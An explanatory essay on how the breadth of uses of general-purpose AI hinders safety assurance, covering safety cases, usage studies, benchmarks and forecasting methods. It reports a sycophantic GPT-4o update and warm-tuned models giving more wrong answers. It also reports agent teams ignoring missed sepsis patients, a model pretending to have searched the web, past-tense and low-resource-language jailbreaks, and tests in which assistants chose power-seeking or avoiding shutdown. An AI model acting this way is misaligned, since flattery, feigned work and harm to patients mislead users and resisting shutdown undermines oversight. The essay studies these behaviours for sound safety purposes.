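# Breadth of use cases as an obstacle to assuring the safety of general-purpose AI

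## Why assuring safety normally starts from a known use

General-purpose AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, can perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one set function. The same system may give medical advice, search computer code for weaknesses and generate photographs for very different users. The model is the trained network inside such a product, and the system is the model plus the interface, filters, tools and instructions through which people use it. A use case is a task that a certain kind of user does with the system in a certain setting, such as a nurse checking a dose on a hospital ward or a teenager asking about the same drug at home.

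Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. In most industries, this work starts from a known use. General-purpose AI has no single known use, so its breadth is an obstacle to assurance even if a given model behaves well.

The best-known statement of the problem is in the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments started at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it for policymakers but make no policy recommendations. A panel from some 30 countries and several international bodies advises them. The interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025,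 and the next, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

In the interim edition, Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks from risk factors. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk factor is a condition that makes risks more likely or more severe. Breadth is a risk factor. A chatbot's ability to do many things doesn't harm anyone by itself, but a developer who never thought of nurses as users is more likely to miss a dangerous answer about a drug.

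### Safety cases and stated operating conditions

Engineers designing a car's brakes know what the brakes are for, which vehicle will carry them and roughly how drivers will treat them, so they can work out what might go wrong. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes their routines for doing this. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team works through a list of prompts, such as the function being missing when wanted, present when unwanted or too strong. For brakes, these correspond to a pedal that does nothing, a car that stops itself on a motorway, and wheels that lock. The engineers then trace each hazard down to the faults that could cause it, and each known component fault up to its effects on the whole system. They add controls, such as a second hydraulic circuit, until no single failure can produce the hazard.

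A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts, and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of tower blocks have since taken it up. The paper cites a definition that ties the safety claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Without a specified application and environment, engineers would not know which hazards to look for or when they had looked enough.

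*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists other conditions the classical method relies on: a precise specification, components that give the same output for the same input, and hazards that analysts can identify systematically. When these conditions are met, a safety case remains largely valid until somebody changes the design.

This method is harder to apply to self-driving cars, because streets are only partly predictable. The industry has responded by limiting the conditions in which a given car may drive itself, such as road layouts, speed limits and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous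 vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as based on a safety case that the manufacturer must make. The law firm Sidley (2026), in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that the draft rules also required manufacturers to define the operational design domain, monitor cars on the road and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

Widening the conditions in which a system will be used means more work. McDermid and colleagues consider taking a self-driving car from France to Germany. Engineers would need to check whether the road signs differ and, where they match, whether they have the same meaning and size, since size affects the distance at which the car can detect them. These questions are answerable, and the engineers can ask them because they know which two countries are involved.

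Safety cases for AI need the same kind of defined scope. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of one such case from Google DeepMind, a complete case should describe the model, the software around it, the tools it can use and the environment it will run in. It should also state the conditions under which the case no longer holds, such as a new model version or a wider deployment.

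### The argument from breadth

General-purpose AI comes without the fence. Put in order, the argument in the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report runs as follows (the numbering is not the writers' own):

1. Whether a system is safe depends on the context in which people use it.
2. People can put almost anything into a general-purpose system and get almost anything out.
3. Nobody can list all the contexts of use in advance.
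4. So nobody can test the system in all of them.
5. So nobody can give a strong assurance that it is safe across all of them.

Almost by definition, whether a machine will cause harm depends on whom it affects and where it is used, so a description of the machine alone cannot settle the question. How much the context matters is an empirical question, and the answer varies. McDermid and colleagues compare one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it touches frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. For text, the January 2025 International AI Safety Report contrasts healthcare, where accuracy is critical, with creative writing, where it is not.

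Anyone with a chatbot can observe step 2. The interim edition contrasts general-purpose models with spam filters. A spam filter's maker can measure with fair confidence how often it marks a good message as spam. Measuring how often a general-purpose model produces toxic language is much harder, partly because people disagree about what is toxic and partly because the answer depends on the prompt and on what the user was trying to do.

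The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is empirical. Bengio and the other writers use the term open-ended domain for a setting with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Their example is language. Humans speak thousands of languages, and to assure a model's safety in each one, a developer would need test questions in that language and people able to judge the answers. Each language also combines with everything else that varies. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer cares about 1,000 languages, 100 tasks and ten kinds of user. That is already a million combinations, without counting different phrasings of the same question. Systems that take in images and audio as well as text have also become common, so a user can now speak a question or photograph a pill bottle. The writers point out that this greatly enlarges the set of contexts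 in which a system might behave harmfully.

The step can fail, though, because a company that sells a model only for summarising invoices, and blocks everything else, has partly closed the list of uses. The list is open because developers choose to offer the model for general use, which also gives it much of its value.

Step 4 follows logically from step 3, because testers cannot test every use if they cannot list them all. It would hold even if the list were complete. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, and although most of them are gibberish, the rest are still too many for any laboratory to test.

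The move from step 4 to step 5 needs more support, because engineers routinely assure systems that have too many possible inputs to test. A chip that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts more than 10 to the power of 38 different pairs, and its makers trust it without trying them all because they can reason from its design to its behaviour. Similarly, Feakins and colleagues observe that an airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions people made throughout its development, and that not crashing in tests is only part of the case for its safety. They criticise AI developers for, in their view, arguing mostly from having found nothing wrong with a finished model. Conventional assurance never depended on exhaustive testing, so the impossibility of testing every input cannot by itself explain why assurance fails for general-purpose AI.

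The argument also needs the premise that developers have no good way to reason from the cases they tested to the ones they did not. This premise is also empirical, and it has good support. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train the network on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues put this reversal at the centre of their account. The difficulty therefore comes from breadth and opacity together. Developers could at least test an opaque model on representative cases if it had one narrow job, and if they thoroughly understood a broad system, they might be able to use something like the reasoning that shows the adding chip works.

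### How the wording changed between editions

The series has moved in the same direction. In the interim edition, the paragraph on breadth includes the statement that computer scientists cannot currently guarantee, for a general-purpose system, that "System X will not do Y". The January 2025 edition puts that statement under a different heading, on how little developers understand of their models' inner workings, which seems a better place for it.

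The May 2024 edition lists breadth first among seven technical risk factors. The January 2025 edition lists six technical challenges, because it merges unintended goals and overtly harmful behaviour into one item. It puts AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human involvement, first and breadth second, though its executive summary still puts breadth first. Its paragraph on breadth is also fuller. It describes both inputs and outputs as open-ended, whereas the interim edition described only outputs that way. It also adds images, audio and thousands of languages, and a remark, more about law than testing, that companies can redirect a system from one application to another to work around rules.

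In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort ten challenges into four categories. They discuss breadth in two places but don't give it its own heading. The first is under the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests before release show and what happens in real use. The third of three limitations they list there is that uses are so diverse that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every way of failing. Their example concerns wording more than use, since researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The second is a passage on many sectors' reliance on a few models. When one model supports products in healthcare, finance and education, neither its developer nor any regulator can easily see everything people do with it, and comprehensive testing before release becomes very difficult.

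The 2026 edition keeps the earlier argument but states it more mildly, with "very difficult" where the two earlier editions said exhaustive testing was not tractable. It also has a narrower scope, limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, which may explain some of the change. The argument's new placement affects how a policymaker is likely to respond to it. A gap in evaluation calls for better tests and unseen uses call for better reporting, but neither remedy addresses the possibility that a safety claim with no stated use is defective from the start.

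### The system-safety objection

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology argues that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, including the operators, the work instructions and the people affected, as well as the software. Dobbe says a model's reliability is a different property, and that neither guarantees the other. A facial recognition program may work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather models in aviation make errors, but flying is safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

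Dobbe also draws on the "curse of flexibility" in software, an idea from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can make, but a programmer can keep adding functions, and patching faults with more code, until the software reaches the limit of what people can understand. In Leveson's view, the most serious trouble comes when a team has no clear idea of the program's job or of the behaviour it must avoid. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case because its makers cannot interpret its inner workings and intend other companies to build products on it, which distances them from the people who know the hospital or road where it will be used.

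Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models. In Dobbe's view, calling a model safe without naming a setting is not a definite claim, and more testing would not make it one. This position is stronger than anything in the International AI Safety Report, which says that breadth makes assurance hard.

That much follows if safety is a property of systems in context. The word "oxymoron" also suggests that a general-purpose model cannot form part of a safe system. But the weather example shows that a fallible component can do its job safely if the people and procedures around it catch its errors. To support the stronger claim, Dobbe has to rely on complexity and opacity, which are properties of particular models and vary in degree. Dobbe partly concedes this in the paper, answering "In some ways, yes" to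 the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reached a related position a year earlier by considering misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked without specifying a context. Its clearest example is a phishing email, which may tell its target that a project deadline is close and include a link to click. The only malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Homework raises the same problem, since the model has no way to determine whether an essay question is an assignment.

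The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it presents its argument as applying less strongly to accidents and bias. It also allows exceptions, notably sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. It originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a correction withdrew this because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. The essay still treats blocking all nude images as a reasonable choice for developers. A blanket refusal can therefore be a sensible rule even where harm depends on context, provided it blocks few enough legitimate uses.

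Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is sound advice about where to put safeguards, but it does little to settle the question of assurance. A developer who builds refusals into a model still can't tell whether the result is safe enough without knowing the context in which it will be used.

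### Hazards that cut across contexts

A better reply comes from within safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" safety for the assessment of a product where people use it, and "upstream" safety for the assessment of a model's general abilities and safeguards apart from any one application. Downstream engineers already recognise "particular risks", which are hazards whose consequences spread far beyond the part that failed. For example, when an aircraft engine bursts its casing, the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines just as the aircraft loses thrust. Engineers can tell that this is serious without knowing the route or the passenger list. McDermid and colleagues tentatively suggest that the dangers on AI developers' lists, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a model that acquires resources to run more copies of itself, are of this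 sort.

If a model is unable to cause unacceptable outcomes, a developer can make a claim about its safety without first listing every use. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gives an example of a safety case built on inability, which would show that a system cannot cause such outcomes in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. Where a model plainly lacks a capability, the argument does not depend on the context of use, whatever evidence is needed to establish that the capability is missing.

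This refutes the unqualified version of the critics' position, that no safety question can be answered until somebody names a use. However, it works only while the model lacks the dangerous ability. Once a model has the ability, its safety depends on the context of use again. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy. They argue that nobody can assess the benefit or risk of an autonomous model outside its application, which might be generating pictures of cats or searching for signs of cancer. Developers can no longer always show that a dangerous ability is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

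The reply never covered ordinary harms, such as a wrong dose or a bad route for a ship. Carmakers have some experience of trying to assess a part before they know where it will go, under a standard that permits a "safety element out of context". One of the upstream and downstream paper's three authors advised on such a part, a flat electric motor. A vehicle might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only at the back. Although the motor had only a handful of possible places in a car, analysing every arrangement proved more complex than analysing one actual design.

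The three authors therefore treat downstream analysis as essential and hope upstream work can inform it, for instance by telling a product's engineers which kinds of failure to expect from the model inside it. They also note that safety engineers may aim for an unsafe failure rate of one in a million hours of operation or lower, while attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. Whether the second figure is as bad as it looks beside the first depends, they add, on the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks largely leave out.

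## Finding out how a model is used and where its safety differs

To supply the missing context, a developer has to learn what people do with the model. Before release there are no users to observe, so experts list possible risks. In threat modelling, a team takes a harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and maps the steps someone could take with the model to cause it. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that Meta uses these exercises to anticipate misuse, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes them in one of its deployment standards. Developers can also use taxonomies, which are lists of risk categories with examples, or hire red teams, who act as attackers to find weaknesses.

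Threat modelling suits misuse, because an attacker has a goal and experts can reason backwards from it. It helps less when a parent asks about a child's fever, because the parent has no malicious goal and the danger is a plausible wrong answer. A taxonomy may well include bad medical advice, but it doesn't specify which patients will ask, how they will word their questions, or what other illnesses they will have. Red teams, unlike a fixed list, can adapt to the system they are testing. Their findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make, and Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

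After release, the developer can learn from users. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and several public platforms collect incidents in which AI caused harm. Both depend on somebody noticing the problem, and a patient who is confidently told the wrong dose has no reason to press thumbs-down. Incident records also don't include the total number of uses, so they can show that a kind of harm happens but not what share of uses it affects.

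### Studies of real conversations

Conversation logs include uses that nobody complained about, but they are private and there are far too many for people to read. AI companies therefore have a language model label each conversation, and their researchers see only the totals.

Economists at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and David Deming of Harvard used this method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). According to OpenAI, they analysed 1.5 million conversations to track consumer use, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The main uses were guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% of the total, according to a second summary, by Empirical Economics of AI. Programming and self-expression both had fairly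 small shares.

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations from Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. The three largest categories, explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), add up to less than half. Earlier editions each drew on a single week, but Anthropic now samples every day, which reveals variation that a single week can miss. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when medical questions, investment decisions and requests for emotional support are more common. Requests for advice about sleep peak at around five in the morning. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

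Use is also becoming less concentrated in a few tasks. PPC Land reports that the March 2026 edition drew on a million conversations from one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of the sample's traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier, according to a NeuronFeed summary. Even perfect tests of those ten tasks would have covered less than a fifth of that traffic.

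Tables of shares can also mislead because a small share can still be many people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users asked about stopping a psychiatric drug, that would be 70,000 people a week, but the topic would not appear in any chart of main uses. To assess safety, a developer needs to know how much harm a wrong answer could do as well as how common the question is.

Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which three outside research groups each designed a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford University group found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent among these conversations. In nearly three-quarters of all conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Users may catch some errors this way, though they varied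 in how well they understood what Claude gave them.

The pilot also exposed a weakness in the method. The labels depend on how a researcher words the question to the labelling model, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. However, WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data. Even accurate labels cover only what the user typed and how the model replied, not whether the user took the advice or what happened next.

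### What benchmarks leave out

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, because they are cheap to repeat. In medicine, such tests are often far from practice. A review in the medical journal JAMA found that only 5% of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, published between 2022 and 2024, used data from real patient care. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the rest as a mix of exam questions, invented patient descriptions and questions written by experts. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* adds that almost 45% of the studies tested medical knowledge and another 19.5% tested diagnosis, while few looked at administrative tasks.

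The review covers only published research, so developers' private tests may be closer to actual use, and newer studies may be better. Still, the mismatch is consistent with the usage figures. Exam questions have one right answer and contain everything needed to find it, whereas people asking for guidance leave things out, hold mistaken beliefs and sometimes want reassurance more than information.

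### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and acknowledges that this raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

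The cause lay partly in training, when the model writes answers, each answer is given several scores, and OpenAI adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

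OpenAI put the update through its usual tests:

| Test | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
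| A/B test (comparing two versions on live users) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers weren't specifically checking for it either, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the unease of a few experienced testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

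The A/B test had a deeper fault. People like flattery, so asking users which version they prefer will tend to reward behaviour that a safety team should want to catch. In a later experiment published in *Science*, participants preferred sycophantic chatbots even when these gave bad advice. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models were also 49% more likely than a human, on average, to affirm the existing view of someone asking for advice.

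OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

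OpenAI also learned that people had started turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago", and admitted that this had not been a primary focus. Ranking uses by volume might not have helped, because self-expression was one of the smaller categories in the ChatGPT usage study, whose sample covers the same spring.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this problem. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but the release tests did not yet include their work. The growth in use of the model for personal advice was harder to predict, as was the combined effect of changes that had each passed testing alone.

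### When a good result does not carry over

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone alone could make a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer without changing the content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

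The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a mistaken belief. The paper's headline range is 10 to 30 points, so the upper end presumably comes from particular pairings of model and question. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the additional errors, not the extra training.

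The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Bengio and colleagues infer from an earlier version of the study that some harms surface only during deployment.

Ibrahim and colleagues exposed the fault with four question sets that developers already use widely, and most of the gap appeared without any emotional remark. A developer who reran those sets after changing the model's tone would have seen the problem in the laboratory. Plain questions miss the extra errors that appear when a user expresses sadness or a false belief, but the researchers exposed those by adding a sentence or two to each question. They also caution that such messages may be rare in practice, and that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

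How a model is set up can matter even when nobody retrains it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single AI agent with a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model, and the team got the same jobs as the single agent. One job was to write a program that decides from hospital records which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

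The researchers had made the goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to prioritize. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task in the study, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

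Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to run the whole program and check for missed patients. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it or explained it away. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any file. The 59-point figure can't be assumed to hold in a real hospital, because the experiment used synthetic patient records and deliberately put goals in conflict. But the result undermines any argument that a system of agents is safe because its model behaved well alone.

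Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages than in others. Bengio and colleagues note that a request in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past them. A refusal rate measured in English is therefore poor evidence of how often a model will refuse requests in Zulu.

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* covers a single product, a telephone agent for patient education, follow-up calls and administrative support that does not make diagnoses. In the study, 6,234 American nurses and physicians evaluated just over 307,000 calls. Bengio and colleagues cite it as showing that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

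It is less clear whether the 307,000 calls were with real patients. Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research*, a page from the company that makes the agent, describes them as "real patient calls". However, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which appears to describe a later stage of the same testing, counts more than 500,000 test calls led by clinicians separately from 115 million live interactions with patients. In an earlier evaluation of the product, nurses and physicians posed as patients. Clinicians probably did the same in the 307,000 calls, so the calls are doubtful evidence about the gap between testing and real use.

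One company's results with a medical-advice agent suggest what a narrow purpose makes possible. Over four versions of the agent, the rate of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. The rate of potentially severe errors first rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. The company could concentrate thousands of clinicians on these calls because it knew what the calls were for.

### Unforeseen failures and untested ones

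Most of the failures in these cases were foreseeable. Ibrahim and colleagues based their hypothesis on long-standing research that found people soften hard truths to keep a relationship warm. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility among bystanders in the 1960s, and an earlier study of AI teams found that they behaved less safely than single agents. Lists of the world's languages were readily available. In each case a developer could have written the test in advance but had no reason to put it ahead of many other possible tests.

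The past-tense trick for getting around a model's safety training is closer to a real surprise, because a threat modeller who lists what attackers want and know has little reason to suspect that verb tense will matter. Foreseeable failures can also turn up in unexpected places. Nobody could have predicted from Mythos Preview's small gap on one task that it would have the largest gap on another.

Someone judging a safety claim should ask for different things depending on whether a failure was foreseeable. If it was, the developer can reasonably be expected to show either a test for it or a reason for not testing. If nobody foresaw the failure, the only protection is to notice it quickly and be able to reverse the change that caused it. OpenAI noticed and reversed its model's flattery within days, but it had favourable conditions because flattery shows up in ordinary conversations and hundreds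 of millions of people were having them. A fault that affected only patients on one uncommon drug could last much longer before anyone saw a pattern.

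## Deciding what limited testing can support

To use invented figures, suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot separately in every combination of 50 languages, 100 tasks, 20 kinds of user and five tool set-ups, such as web search on or off. That makes 500,000 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 tests with no failures. Testing every combination this way would take about 150 million tests.

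Even 150 million tests would be too few to support a claim about every combination. If the true failure rate were 1% in each, about 25,000 combinations would still pass all 300 tests by luck. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination, the developer would need roughly 1,600 clean tests in each, or 800 million. Machines could run that many, but each test also needs a realistic question and a reliable way to judge the answer.

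### What a clean result proves

The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* random tests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

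| Random tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would mean in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a billion uses is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, while a typical test set has hundreds or thousands.

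A random sample can also miss a use. If a use makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 10,000 won't include it. If it does appear, it will probably appear only once or twice, and a couple of good answers prove very little. Collecting 300 examples by random sampling would take about 3 million conversations, so a developer who is worried about a rare use has to search for examples of it deliberately.

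The count of 150 million assumes that the combinations are independent, so that a developer can infer nothing about Spanish from a pass in French. This is too pessimistic, because the same network answers in both languages and many faults will show up in both. If language, task, user and tools instead each affect the failure rate separately, 30,000 tests, a five-thousandth of the original number, would be enough to cover each task 300 times, each language 600 times, and each kind of user and tool set-up more often still, provided they were spread evenly. This smaller number is inadequate where a fault depends on several factors at once, as with the warm-toned models that made more mistakes when a user was both emotional and misinformed, because it would leave at least 470,000 combinations untested.

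The rule of three can understate the failure rate, because its upper limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the tests leave out a tenth of real use, 10,000 clean results are compatible with an overall failure rate of about 10%, because the system could fail every time in that missing tenth. The limit also depends on whoever marks the answers noticing every failure. If they notice only half, the correct limit is twice as high.

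Many safety tests are unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI built one of its standard test sets from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Such tests help find weaknesses, but their error rates can't support a claim about how often users will encounter a failure.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct remedy is to test models on what people really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool.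 The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then compare that forecast with real traffic.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases where the replays could be compared with OpenAI's hard prompts, and where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the hard prompts seven times, which is about what chance would give.

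For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did little better than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and showed no overall advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Their advantage was clearer in the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and they were more accurate in eight of those. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

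The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Until such a simulation exists, claims based on these forecasts need a wide margin of error.

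Testing is still likely to miss very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, the same limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean samples. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of catching even one example is about 10%.

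The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the interface that other companies use to build products on the model. Those products may well include many of the uses OpenAI knows least about. Old conversations also can't include uses that only become possible with a new model's abilities, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in ability.

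An independent evaluator could use the method to make a rough check on a developer's figures without access to its logs. When the researchers replayed conversations from the public WildChat collection, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Replays still depend on somebody deciding what counts as a failure. To find kinds of failure that nobody has listed, OpenAI has AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then ask whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. This could detect a patronising or evasive answer, but it would be less useful for detecting a wrong answer that leaves the user happy.

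### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues address the difference in scale between testing and use. A single reply either contains instructions for making a poison or doesn't, so a thousand refusals all look the same. But the same prompt can produce different replies on different attempts. One prompt might get the harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and another once in a billion, and measuring these probabilities shows how close each prompt came to getting that answer.

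Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Much of the danger often comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers study how the highest probability rises as they add more prompts. They convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*). For the worst prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger deployment.

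The misuse test used generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because a developer who relied on one could release a dangerous model.

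Another of their experiments comes closer to the problem of breadth. The researchers had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each defining an assistant with its own personality and field, such as sales or medicine. They then gave the assistants multiple-choice questions in which the bad answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere. They used a small test to forecast the worst assistant's chance of choosing the bad answer, and the forecast was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points where no assistant in the small test had favoured the bad answer, which is the situation a developer would most want to forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in real work.

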